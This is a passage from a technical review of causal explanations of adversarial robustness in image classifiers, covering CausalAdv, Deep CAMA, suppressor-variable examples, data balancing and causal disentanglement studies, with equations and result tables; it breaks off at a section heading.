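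$$CE\big(h(X+E_{adv}),Y\big)+\gamma\,CE\big(h(X),Y\big)+\lambda\Big[CE\big(g(s(X+E_{adv})),Y\big)+\beta\,CE\big(g(s(X)),Y\big)\Big]$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. g is a second classifier that predicts the label from s(X), an estimate meant to combine the image with its style. Because g and h share most of their layers, training g also changes h.

With λ and γ both set to zero, only the error of h on attacked images remains, which is standard adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues point this out themselves. They also show that their method contains TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from 2019. To get it, they set λ to zero, keep γ above zero, and replace the label in the attacked-image term with the network's own prediction for the ordinary image:

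$$CE\big(h(X+E_{adv}),h(X)\big)+\gamma\,CE\big(h(X),Y\big)$$

TRADES thus trains the network to classify ordinary images correctly and to give an attacked copy the same prediction as the original. A larger γ favours accuracy over stability. Neither method needs a causal graph, so anything the graph adds to CausalAdv must come from the terms weighted by λ.

### How CausalAdv estimates style

CIFAR-10 has no labels for style, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the network itself. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers r(X), and the last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W_c to get a score for each class. They treat the scores as the estimate of content. For style, they choose a second matrix W_s whose outputs are uncorrelated with the scores, and add Gaussian noise:

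$$\hat c(X)=W_c\,r(X),\qquad \hat s(X)=W_s\,r(X)+\sigma n,\qquad W_s M W_c^{\top}=0$$

M is the covariance matrix of r(X), and n is standard normal noise. If r(X) is Gaussian, uncorrelated outputs are also independent, as the graph requires of content and style. When g is linear, Jensen's inequality gives an upper bound on the average loss that depends only on W_s r(X) and σ, so the noise does not have to be sampled.

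In a ResNet-18, r(X) has 512 entries, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so "style" covers about 500 directions that the last layer doesn't use. These may reflect the lighting, but they may equally reflect details of the animal that the classifier doesn't need. Adding noise to them is also quite different from photographing the same animal in another light and checking whether the prediction changes.

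The independence assumption is also hard to reconcile with the loss. Training rewards h for predicting the label from the content estimate and g for predicting it from the style estimate. If both did so reliably, the two estimates couldn't be independent, because each would reveal the label and therefore something about the other. The proof avoids this conflict only by assuming that r(X) is Gaussian, which is unlikely when a network has learned to sort its values into ten classes.

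### Where the gains came from

Zhang and colleagues compared each method with and without the style term on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. The PGD-20 attack uses 20 steps of projected gradient descent. AutoAttack combines several attacks and has no settings to tune. WRN-34-10 is a larger network than ResNet-18. The "best checkpoint" is the best version saved during training, and the "last checkpoint" is the final one.

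| Test | Adversarial training | With style term | TRADES | With style term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no attack, best checkpoint | 83.56% | 80.42% | 81.39% | 81.22% |
| ResNet-18, PGD-20, best checkpoint | 51.92% | 54.44% | 53.64% | 54.55% |
| ResNet-18, PGD-20, last checkpoint | 46.38% | 51.82% | 52.80% | 53.64% |
| WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | 49.58% | 51.56% | 52.46% | 54.09% |

These were real gains for their time. The standard deviation for ResNet-18 under PGD-20 was below 0.2 points at the best checkpoint, and the improvement held up under AutoAttack. But other additions achieved similar gains. TRADES alone raised the 51.92% to 53.64%, and Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of its extra term as close to that of their own. Under AutoAttack, a 2020 method that normalises the network's features and weights reached 53.74%, only slightly below their best result.

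The gain over adversarial training was about twice as large at the last checkpoint as at the best one. Adversarial training tends to overfit. After a certain point, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. Any addition to training that discourages overfitting (a regulariser) should help most at that stage. Reduced overfitting would explain the results at least as well as the idea that the network had stopped relying on style.

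An ablation, in which researchers remove or change one part of a method, could help separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues dropped terms from the loss, tried five values of λ, and compared a linear g with a neural network. The full gain of 2.52 points required the neural network, while a linear g, for which they had derived their bound, gave a gain of 1.44 points. Other values of λ gave gains of 1.2 to 1.7 points. These tests all vary the amount or form of the extra training, and none replaces the style estimate with something other than style.

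A more informative control would keep g, the noise and the weight λ, but give g a random projection of r(X) or a copy of the content estimate. If the gain remained, the split between content and style would be unnecessary. If it disappeared, the split would matter in some way, but that wouldn't show that the leftover directions represent style.

Zhang and colleagues sorted images into ten groups by how much the attack changed the prediction once they took style into account, and found that their method helped most on images where the change was large. Almost any successful defence would show the same pattern, because those are the images on which attacks do the most damage.

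*CausAdv* (2024), which proposes a way of detecting adversarial examples, also classes CausalAdv as a variant of adversarial training. It argues that CausalAdv's reliance on style limits it on datasets with little style, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST, but the published figures don't support this. On MNIST, the style term raised accuracy under PGD from 95.75% to 96.37%. This removed about 15% of the remaining errors, compared with 5% on CIFAR-10, so the method's success may not come from style.

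Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) arrive at a similar method from a different graph in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*. They treat style as a confounder that affects both the image and the prediction. They add Gaussian noise to a middle layer and call it an instrumental variable, meaning a variable that is independent of the confounder and affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. An extra loss penalises the network if its prediction responds more strongly to some draws of noise than to others. This makes the network respond more evenly whether or not there is a confounder.

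On MNIST, their method raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 41.8% to 53.7%, while adversarial training reached 69.8%. Hua and colleagues also assume that style features are non-robust and content features are robust, which makes their causal terms new names for those of the non-robust-feature account. A collider graph and a confounder graph both led to noisy internal features, an extra loss and better results than the baseline, so we can't tell from the improvement which graph is right.

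In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also add "causal" losses to adversarial training, but they specify in advance that the non-causal factor is the image's background. To measure its influence, they fill the main object with noise and check how confident a classifier remains. This is much closer to an intervention than the projection in CausalAdv.

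### A style reading unrelated to the label

A constructed example shows what the collider graph can explain. It has two measurements in place of an image. Let the label Y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let it stand for the content too. Let the style S be the lighting, which is independent of Y and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4. The measurements are:

$$X_1=Y+S,\qquad X_2=0.01\,S$$

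X₁ mixes content with lighting, and X₂ is a faint reading of the lighting alone. The rule sign(X₁ − 100·X₂) is always right, because the lighting cancels out and leaves Y. But if an attacker shifts X₂ by 0.02 in the direction of Y, the result changes from Y to −Y, so the rule is always wrong. The rule has to multiply X₂ by 100 to cancel the lighting, which also multiplies the attacker's shift by 100.

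A classifier that uses X₁ alone is right 69% of the time, and a shift of 0.02 hardly affects it. A classifier that uses X₂ alone can't beat chance, because X₂ is uncorrelated with the label.

Statisticians call a variable like X₂ a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses the same example without the factor of 0.01. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) illustrates the idea with a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need a patient's age to interpret the reading. The paper suggests that lighting, weather or an object in front of the main one could be suppressors in photographs.

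The example also reproduces the wrong-label result. Give each data point a random target T, and shift X₂ by 0.02 in the direction that pushes the rule towards T. Then train a linear discriminant, which looks for the combination of measurements that best separates the class averages relative to the spread within each class. In the new data, the average of X₁ is 0 for both targets, and the average of X₂ is −0.02·T. Within each target class, X₁ has variance 5, X₂ has variance 0.0004, and their covariance is 0.04. The discriminant weights are therefore proportional to:

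$$\begin{pmatrix}5&0.04\\0.04&0.0004\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0\\-0.02\end{pmatrix}\;\propto\;\begin{pmatrix}1\\-125\end{pmatrix}$$

On the original data, X₁ − 125·X₂ equals Y − 0.25·S, whose sign matches the true label 97.7% of the time. Style can therefore make one classifier vulnerable, and help another learn from wrong labels, without being correlated with the label.

With this, Zhang and colleagues could answer the wrong-label experiments better than they do in their paper, because style helps here only when the classifier combines it with content.

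The non-robust-feature account also covers this example. The combination X₁ − 100·X₂ has mean zero and variance one, as Ilyas and colleagues' definitions require. Its usefulness is 1, and the attack on X₂ lowers this to −1. The combination is therefore a useful non-robust feature, and their account also implies that a classifier will learn it, an attacker can reverse it, and wrong-label training can work. The graph explains why the feature is useful even though one of its parts is not.

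The example also contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that vulnerable networks fail to extract content. Here the vulnerable rule extracts it perfectly. When the lighting changes, X₁ and X₂ change together, so the prediction stays the same. The robust classifier uses only X₁, so it responds to a change in lighting as if the content had changed.

Adversarial training would produce that robust classifier. No linear rule does better than X₁ alone against shifts in X₂ of up to 0.02. Accuracy on ordinary data would fall from 100% to 69%, and predictions would become more sensitive to lighting. Something similar may happen with real data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that adversarial training can reduce robustness to changes in the data distribution, though it also finds exceptions.

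The example also shows a weakness in how CausalAdv estimates style. For the fragile rule, the only direction uncorrelated with the score is X₂, so the method correctly identifies the lighting as style. Once the classifier uses X₁ alone, the uncorrelated direction is X₁ − 125·X₂. CausalAdv would now treat this direction as style, although it measures the content almost perfectly and predicts the label with 97.7% accuracy. The estimate depends on what the classifier ignores, even though the process that produced the data hasn't changed.

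A map of what the classifier uses also wouldn't show whether a factor is linked to the label. Wilming and colleagues show that most of the explanation methods they studied assign importance to a suppressor, and that these methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounders. If a map highlights the background, the background may predict the label, or the classifier may use it to correct its reading of the object.

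### Goh's mixture and the wrong-label data

The lighting example resembles a known objection to the definition of non-robust features. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) studies linear features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. Among the main directions of variation in the data, the non-robust ones tended to be less useful, and none stood out as both non-robust and useful. Goh therefore combined directions to build features that were both.

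Adding many fragile features that are each nearly useless can produce a useful one. For instance, if 400 uncorrelated features each have a usefulness of 0.02, their rescaled sum has a usefulness of 0.4. Goh considers this closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. But a mix of one useful robust feature and one useless fragile feature also meets their definition, even though the fragile part carries no information about the label.

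Engstrom and colleagues argue that the fixed-target result rules out this mixture because its useful part would still point to the original class.

In the lighting example too, X₁ is useful and robust, X₂ is useless and fragile, and the attack changes only X₂. But a classifier trained on the example's fixed-target data is perfect. With two classes, every label is swapped, and X₁ points to the wrong one. However, X₁ − 100·X₂ equals the new label exactly, so the discriminant recovers the original rule.

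The difference lies in whether the useless feature is related to the noise in the useful one. To check this, keep X₁ as it is but replace X₂ with 0.01 times a separate random variable, which has the same variance as the lighting and is independent of both lighting and label. This is Goh's mixture in the simplest form. The accuracies on unaltered data, calculated for linear discriminants, are:

| Rule or training data | X₂ measures the lighting | X₂ is independent noise |
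|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 69% | 69% |
| X₁ − 100·X₂ | 100% | 64% |
| Trained on random targets | 97.7% | 50% |
| Trained on fixed targets | 100% | 41% |

With independent noise, Engstrom and colleagues' argument holds, and fixed-target training does worse than chance. Ordinary training wouldn't favor this mixture anyway, because X₁ does better alone. With a suppressor, however, adding the fragile part raises accuracy from 69% to 100%. The wrong-label experiments therefore rule out Goh's mixture as the main explanation, but they don't rule out fragile features that help a classifier correct for style.

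### Balancing style across labels

The graph does add one prediction, about what happens when someone balances the data. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, analyse a common procedure that makes the label Y independent of a nuisance factor Z, such as the type of background. It gives each example the weight:

$$\frac{P(Y)\,P(Z)}{P(Y,Z)}$$

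In the lighting example, label and lighting are already independent, so every weight is 1. Balancing leaves the data unchanged, and training produces the same fragile rule.

In a modified version of the example, a confounder links style to the label. S is +1 or −1 and agrees with Y in 90% of cases. X₂ is still 0.01·S, but X₁ is now Y plus independent noise with variance 4, so style no longer affects it. The best classifier relies mostly on X₂ and is right about 90% of the time. A shift of 0.02 can reverse the sign of X₂, which reduces accuracy to about 4%. Once the data are balanced, X₂ is uncorrelated with the label, and X₁ contains no style noise for it to cancel. The best classifier then uses only X₁, with an accuracy of 69% that the small shift hardly affects.

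Both versions contain a useful non-robust feature, but balancing style removes the vulnerability only in the second. The non-robust-feature account could explain either outcome afterwards by recalculating each feature's usefulness on the balanced data. It doesn't predict which factor to balance or whether balancing it will help, because it has no variable for style. By Musgrave's criterion, this prediction therefore counts in favor of the causal account.

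Schrouff and colleagues tested the confounder half of it, but they changed the link between style and label rather than attacking the networks. They covered the top of each MNIST picture with red or blue noise, whose colour was strongly linked to the label, and trained networks to tell whether the digit was small or large. On new pictures without this link, accuracy was 71.7% overall and 38.0% for the worst-performing group. Balancing raised these figures to 88.0% and 83.6%, and the researchers could no longer recover the colour from the network's internal features.

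Balancing failed when the visible colour depended on both the label and the nuisance factor. Accuracy was 67.2%, and 0% for the worst group. The causal graph leads one to expect this failure because the colour is a collider. The label and the nuisance factor were independent in the balanced data but became dependent again given the picture.

To apply the test to adversarial examples, researchers would need a style factor that they can measure and that a small perturbation can alter. They would balance that factor across labels, train an ordinary network and attack the network. For a single measured factor, they could check the collider graph before training anything, because a clear correlation between that factor and the label in the raw data would contradict the assumption that style and content are independent.

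A poor result from balancing wouldn't prove the collider graph right, because another confounder could also explain it. In a set of celebrity photographs where blond hair is linked to perceived gender, Schrouff and colleagues found that balancing raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 31.4% to 67.4%, still far below the overall accuracy of 83.9%. Further tests suggested another confounder, which balancing on gender alone can't remove.

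For the colour that depended on both label and nuisance factor, they found a better remedy, which penalises a network if its predictions vary with the nuisance factor among pictures with the same label. It markedly improved accuracy for the worst group. In the lighting example, this penalty would make a classifier easier to attack, because it would push it towards the fragile rule, which a shift of 0.02 can always reverse. That rule incurs no penalty because its output equals Y in any lighting, while using X₁ alone does incur one.

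## Whether a causal model of image manipulation needs its causal notation

CausalAdv uses a causal graph to derive a loss. Without its style terms, that loss reduces to known forms of adversarial training. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a causal graph into the classifier. Their model, Deep CAMA, learns how a label and other causes produce an image, then works backwards from an image to its label. In the published reviews from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where they presented it, one reviewer and the meta-reviewer, who weighs up the reviews, thought the model didn't need causal language.

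### How Deep CAMA classifies an image

In the simplest version of the graph, three independent causes have arrows to the image X. Y is the label. M stands for manipulations, meaning anything that someone could change artificially, such as the position of a digit. Z stands for the remaining causes, such as the writer's hand. M and Z are both style, since neither causes the label. Zhang, Zhang and Li define a valid perturbation as an intervention on M that leaves Y and Z as they were. The graph gives this model:

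$$p(x,y,z,m)=p(y)\,p(z)\,p(m)\,p(x|y,z,m)$$

An ordinary network goes straight from image to label. Deep CAMA learns p(x|y,z,m), the probability of an image given its causes, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y|x)=\frac{p(y)\,p(x|y)}{p(x)}$$

Computing p(x|y) exactly would require averaging over every possible value of M and Z, which takes too long. Deep CAMA is a variational autoencoder, so it has a second set of networks that generate likely values for these hidden causes. For each candidate label, it uses one generated value of M and several of Z to estimate how probable the image would be. It then picks the label with the highest estimate, after adjusting for how common each label is.

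During training on unaltered images, M is zero, which Zhang, Zhang and Li write as do(m=0). Training can also include manipulated images. This requires knowing which images were manipulated, but not how.

Zhang, Zhang and Li also use the graph to adapt the model to a new manipulation. If only M has changed, the effects of Y and Z on the image should stay the same, so they update only the networks that deal with M. They do this by fine-tuning on unlabelled test images to make those images more probable under the model.

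### Results on shifted and attacked images

The main tests used MNIST digits. An ordinary network trained on centred digits became less accurate as the test digits moved up or sideways. When its training data also included digits shifted in one direction, it became worse at handling shifts in the other.

Deep CAMA did only slightly better than this network before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on as little as 1% of the shifted test images clearly improved its accuracy, and fine-tuning on horizontal shifts didn't reduce its accuracy on vertical ones.

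Zhang, Zhang and Li then tried two attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and one that takes a single gradient step. Without adversarial training, Deep CAMA withstood both better than the ordinary network, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 percentage points on MNIST.

Deep CAMA was also tested on telling aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10, a two-class task chosen because models of this kind scored below 50% on the full ten-class task. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 88.85%, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary network. Fine-tuning usually added 5 to 8 points but failed against the strongest PGD attack.

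The aeroplane and frog test used the same adversarial images before and after fine-tuning, so the attacker could not adapt to the updated network. A new attack on that network might have worked better.

The graph also doesn't match gradient attacks. M has no incoming arrows, but a gradient attack depends on the label and on the network under attack. Zhang, Zhang and Li acknowledge that their design excludes such attacks and that these may not be valid perturbations by their definition. CausalAdv's graph does include the missing arrows. Deep CAMA's resistance to PGD is useful, but its graph didn't predict that result.

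### The reviewers' objection

The causal aspect of Deep CAMA is "somewhat decorative", according to NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020). The meta-reviewer thought the paper could drop all the causal notions, because the do-operator in this model is the same as ordinary conditioning. The meta-reviewer added that the authors never used the model for a true intervention or a counterfactual. One reviewer described Deep CAMA as a conditional variational autoencoder with its hidden variables split into two groups. Conditional variational autoencoders are an existing type of model that generates images from a label and hidden variables.

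A counterfactual here would be how this particular image would have looked if M had been different. One demonstration in the published paper comes close to this. Given a shifted digit, the model infers its hidden causes, sets M to zero and redraws the same digit in the centre. But the classifier doesn't use these redrawn images to choose a label.

On the notation, the reviewers were right about the graph that Deep CAMA uses. Suppose that M affects neither Y nor Z, and that Z contains every other cause of the image. Then:

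$$P(x|do(m),y)=\sum_z P(z|y)\,P(x|m,y,z)$$

$$P(x|m,y)=\sum_z P(z|m,y)\,P(x|m,y,z)$$

The two are equal whenever M and Z are independent given Y, as they are in this graph. Zhang, Zhang and Li make the same reduction, noting that M has no incoming arrows.

Selecting digits at a given position can produce different images from moving digits there if position is linked to handwriting. Suppose 10% of all sevens slant backwards, but 80% of those near the left edge do, because writers who slant their sevens backwards also tend to start further left. If we take sevens at random and move them to the left edge, only 10% will slant backwards.

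Zhang, Zhang and Li also draw graphs in which the label affects M, such as a digit's position, or a confounder affects both. In these graphs P(x|do(m),y) still equals P(x|m,y), because the label is already fixed, but P(y|m) no longer equals P(y). Suppose that ones and sevens are equally common, 90% of the digits on the right are sevens, and a smudged digit on the right looks as much like a one as a seven. Conditioning on its position gives a 90% probability that it is a seven, but the probability is 50% if someone moved it there regardless of what it was.

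In that situation the do-operator matters, because it specifies that the classifier should ignore the link between position and label. However, Deep CAMA's experiments don't test this. The model is designed for manipulations unrelated to the class, and the paper leaves those related to the class to future work.

In their reply to NeurIPS, Zhang, Zhang and Li rejected the comparison with a conditional variational autoencoder, citing their definition of valid manipulations, the version of their model for tabular data, and the fine-tuning, which another reviewer had also considered new. They also added such an autoencoder as a baseline, along with a deep variational information bottleneck, which compresses an image into a noisy code before classifying it. Both nearly matched Deep CAMA on vertical shifts but did much worse under PGD. The reviewer who had asked for the baselines kept the original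 assessment and recommended giving them the same fine-tuning.

The PGD result doesn't show whether the causal graph helped. Both baselines predict the label from the image, whereas Deep CAMA models how the label produces the image. Zhang, Zhang and Li attribute the difference in robustness to this generative structure, and cite earlier work in which generative classifiers without a causal graph were also more robust. A better control would be the reviewer's simpler model, which has a label and a single group of hidden causes, and classifies by Bayes' rule. If it performed as well as Deep CAMA, the split between M and Z would be unnecessary.

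The meta-reviewer suggested another explanation, that Deep CAMA was robust because its accuracy was low to begin with. This is less of a problem on MNIST, but the meta-reviewer thought MNIST was too easy a dataset to settle the question.

### Income, debt and the ratio between them

Intervening and conditioning differ more clearly when changing one input also changes another. *Where and How to Attack?* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants on income, credit history and debt-to-income ratio. An applicant who earns 40,000 and owes 20,000 has a ratio of 50%. If their income rises to 50,000, the ratio falls to 40%. An attack that changes the income but leaves the ratio at 50% produces the wrong ratio for this applicant.

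They work out the consequences in a linear model. With every coefficient and variance set to 1, it becomes:

$$y=x_1+u_y,\qquad x_2=x_3+y+u_2$$

Here y is the quantity to predict, and x₁, x₃ and the two noise terms u are independent. x₁ is a cause of y, x₂ is an effect of y, and x₃ is another cause of x₂. The best linear prediction is:

$$\hat y=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_3$$

x₃ is a suppressor, like the faint reading of the lighting in the earlier constructed example, and helps to correct x₂. None of the following changes affects the true value of y:

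| Change to the inputs | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|
| Raise x₂ by 1 | +0.5 |
| Raise x₃ by 1, so that x₂ also rises by 1 | 0 |
| Raise x₃ by 1 but hold x₂ fixed | −0.5 |

An attacker can fool this model by editing the record directly, but not by changing only x₃ in the real world and accepting what happens to x₂. Cai and colleagues prove more generally that intervening on another cause of y's effects leaves the correct rule for predicting y unchanged, whereas intervening on an effect of y changes it.

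Changing x₂ has no effect on x₁ or x₃, but a purely correlational description would miss this. In the data, when x₂ is higher by 1, x₁ and x₃ are each higher by 0.25 on average, so someone who followed these correlations to make a realistic attack would change all three. Changing x₁ would alter y, so the right answer would change as well.

Schölkopf and colleagues make a related point about credit scores. People can improve their score by paying off debt or by moving to a wealthier neighbourhood. Both may predict repayment, but only paying off debt probably makes repayment more likely, so a scoring system that used only causes of repayment would be harder to game.

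The non-robust-feature account can describe these attacks once someone has specified the perturbation set, but it doesn't determine which changes belong in the set, as the causal graph does. This makes no difference for ordinary adversarial examples, where the attacker overwrites pixel values in an image file. Changing one value has no effect on the others, so a size limit is enough to define the set.

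Researchers can also make realistic attacks without a graph. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a 2025 review, notes that attacks which ignore the dependencies between features produce invalid data that experts or automated checks often detect. *CaFA* (2025) automatically mines the data for rules about which values can't occur together, and uses them to avoid producing invalid data.

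Such rules could exclude a record with an income of 50,000, a debt of 20,000 and a ratio of 50%. They would allow one with an income of 50,000, a debt of 25,000 and a ratio of 50%, which is possible but isn't the record the original applicant would have after a pay rise. The rules may be enough if an attacker only needs a plausible record, but predicting the result of a particular action also requires knowing the causal direction.

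### Moving the light or the shadow

Cai and colleagues tested their theory on simple computer-generated pictures of a pendulum and its shadow. A network had to predict which of 50 intervals contained the pendulum's angle. The pendulum and the light together determine the shadow's length and position. Moving the light should therefore not fool the network, since the shadow moves with it, but changing the shadow directly should.

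When they used a simulator to make the altered pictures, this is what happened. Random changes to the light angle almost never fooled the network, while changes to the shadow did. The results were quite different when a learned image generator made the pictures. These are the success rates against a ResNet-50:

| Variable changed | Attack guided by the network's gradients | Random change |
|---|---|---|
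| Light angle | 75.3% | 57.7% |
| Shadow length | 98.6% | 84.2% |
| Shadow position | 95.0% | 72.2% |
| All three | 99.4% | 87.6% |

Changing the light angle was still the weakest attack, but its effect was substantial. Cai and colleagues suggest that this is because the gradients exploit weaknesses in the network and the generator's pictures are imperfect. The random changes used no gradients and still succeeded 57.7% of the time, so the imperfect pictures probably explain most of the effect. Passing pictures through the generator without changing any variable would show how much of it they explain.

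The simulator result supports the causal account because the graph indicates in advance which change should be harmless. The result also shows that a realistic attack can be weak. Moving a light is easy and produces a picture that still obeys the laws of optics. The attacks on the shadow worked, but they required a shadow that the light couldn't have cast.

In another test, on artificial tabular data, some attacks caused larger errors when they changed an effect of the target and everything that followed from it than when they changed that effect alone. The values left unchanged had presumably kept the prediction closer to the right answer.

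Zhang, Zhang and Li had run a similar experiment with artificial tabular data and found that an ordinary network did badly when they shifted other causes of the target's effects and let the effects change in response. Deep CAMA did much better. Cai and colleagues' theorem implies that the correct prediction rule is the same before and after such a shift, so an ideal ordinary network would have done well too. The network in the experiment had only 450 training examples, and the shift probably moved the inputs outside the range it had learned. Deep CAMA's assumptions about the graph may have helped it to extrapolate. With a wrong graph, it still did better than the ordinary network when the mistakes were small, but its accuracy fell as they increased.

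Cai and colleagues' method is also limited mainly by its need for a graph. The pendulum's graph follows from geometry, but for celebrity photographs they had to take one from earlier research. They think gaps in that graph may explain why their attack succeeded only 75.8% of the time against a ResNet-50 that ordinary PGD always fooled.

### Whether causal predictors are harder to attack

Schölkopf and colleagues expect adversarial examples to be harder to find if a predictor approximates the causal mechanism behind the labels. They reason that a causal mechanism stays valid under every allowed intervention, so a predictor that matches it should too. They assume that the classifier predicts an effect from its cause. An earlier paper, *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), suggested that adversarial examples might even be impossible in such problems. Kilbertus and colleagues wrote in 2018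 that adversarial examples occur when a model infers causes from effects. They knew of only one apparent exception, and they argued that it also fitted the pattern.

It isn't obvious which problems meet the assumption. Schölkopf and colleagues describe three ways to collect handwritten digits. If a writer receives a list of labels and writes the digits, the label causes the image. If the writer chooses the digits and records the labels, the label and the image have a common cause. If someone looks at finished images and labels them, the image causes the label. People label many photograph collections this last way, and networks trained on them are still easy to fool.

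Schölkopf and colleagues could answer that those networks approximate the mechanism badly. They allow in a footnote that attacks may exploit the quality of the approximation. But if a poor approximation explains every successful attack, no attack can count against the expectation. Researchers can test the expectation only if they can measure how causal a predictor is without attacking it.

Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement*, tried something close to this. They took four models that aim to separate content from style and measured how well each one did so:

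- Deep CAMA, without fine-tuning.
- CausalAdv.
- CaaM, which uses an attention mechanism and was designed to recognise objects in unusual surroundings.
- DICE, which obtains a style signal by masking the pixels that matter most to another classifier.

Their measure of separation is 1 minus the distance correlation between a model's content and style signals. Distance correlation is 0 only if two variables are independent, so a score of 1 means complete separation. They trained each model on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which gave 12 data points, and attacked the trained models in seven ways. Models with better separation tended to lose fewer percentage points under attack (correlation −0.82, p = 0.001).

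The results on the two harder datasets show why this is weak evidence. Accuracy under attack is the average over the seven attacks:

| Model and dataset | Separation | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CAMA, CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 35.1% | 23.3% |
| CausalAdv, CIFAR-10 | 0.845 | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| DICE, CIFAR-10 | 0.332 | 79.3% | 39.7% |
| CaaM, CIFAR-10 | 0.064 | 83.6% | 4.5% |
| Deep CAMA, CIFAR-100 | 0.905 | 15.2% | 9.2% |
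| CausalAdv, CIFAR-100 | 0.896 | 52.4% | 23.7% |
| DICE, CIFAR-100 | 0.196 | 52.1% | 22.3% |
| CaaM, CIFAR-100 | 0.315 | 54.7% | 1.7% |

Deep CAMA's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by only 6 points, but it started at only 15%. The correlation between separation and accuracy under attack was 0.43, which isn't statistically significant with 12 data points. When the loss is measured as a share of initial accuracy instead of in points, its correlation with separation is −0.72, so low initial accuracy doesn't explain the whole pattern.

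CaaM, unlike CausalAdv and DICE, did not use adversarial training, which could explain its collapse without any reference to style. Leaving out CaaM's three results weakens the main correlation from −0.82 to about −0.48, which is too weak to rule out chance with nine points. The original 12 points also aren't independent, since they come from only four models.

CausalAdv and DICE make a fairer comparison because both used adversarial training and the same ResNet-18 architecture. On CIFAR-100, their separation scores were 0.896 and 0.196, but their accuracies under attack differed by only 1.4 points. On CIFAR-10, those accuracies differed by 5.7 points. The better-separated model was more accurate under attack on both datasets, so separation may help a little, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

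A high score also doesn't show that a model has found an image's style, because a signal of pure noise would be perfectly separated from the content. CausalAdv's style signal was nearly useless for reconstructing the image, which is further reason to doubt that it represents style. Ness and colleagues discuss the noise problem and caution that four models and three fairly simple datasets can't support definite conclusions. They also noticed that late in DICE's training on CIFAR-100, separation increased while accuracy under attack fell.

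Later work leaves open whether better-separated representations make networks robust or robust training separates the representations. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that adding diffusion models, a type of image generator, to adversarial training made networks more robust and their internal features easier to separate. This is separation into many individual features, not into content and style, but it suggests that robust training may itself produce better-separated representations.

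Newer models that separate causal from non-causal factors have also done well under attack. *CausalDiff* (Zhang and Chen, 2024) used a diffusion model to do this and reached an average accuracy of 86.39% on CIFAR-10 under attacks not seen in training, 4.01 points above earlier defences. *Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports better resistance to a gradient attack for models that learn from a few examples per class. Both papers compare whole methods, so the gains may not come from the separation.

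Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of this separation in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*. They found that models lost more accuracy on data from interventions if their internal representations still linked the altered variable to its usual causes, and that training models to remove this link reduced the drop in accuracy. They studied changes in the data distribution, not attacks. A similar test for attacks would vary the separation within one architecture while keeping the adversarial training the same.

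## Features that work for supervised learning and fail for self-supervised learning

The networks in the wrong-label experiments were all supervised, meaning they trained directly on labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether non-robust features also help networks that learn from images alone. The features helped these networks much less, and the paper concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

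### Three ways to learn without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on a task whose answers come from the images themselves. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images. Masked image modelling hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in. Diffusion training adds noise to images and trains the network to predict the noise. Each method produces an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers. To score an encoder, researchers freeze it and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict labels from its output.

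Li and colleagues followed the procedures of Ilyas and colleagues to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They trained an encoder on each version with each of the four methods (the three above and supervised learning), trained a probe on the same version, and tested it on ordinary photographs. Some methods do better than others even on the original images, so they used a relative score. If U(g,T) is the accuracy of method T on version g of the data, then:

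$$RU(g,T)=\frac{U(g,T)}{U(\text{original},T)},\qquad CRU(g)=\min_{T} RU(g,T)$$

The second quantity is the worst relative score among the four methods.

| Data | Diffusion | Worst of four methods |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.831 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.512 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.861 | 0.672 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.141 | 0.134 |

Supervised learning scored 0.645 on the non-robust version of Tiny-ImageNet, far above diffusion's 0.141.

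Even the lowest scores are probably better than chance. For a method with 80% accuracy on the original CIFAR-10, a score of 0.307 corresponds to about 25% accuracy, while guessing gives 10%. For a method with 40% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, 0.134 corresponds to about 5%, ten times the rate of guessing. Some of the accuracy above chance may come from robust features, since Goh reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 using only robust features that had leaked into the random-target data. The worst-case score depends on the list of methods, because adding another method can lower it but never raise it.

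### Where the labels enter

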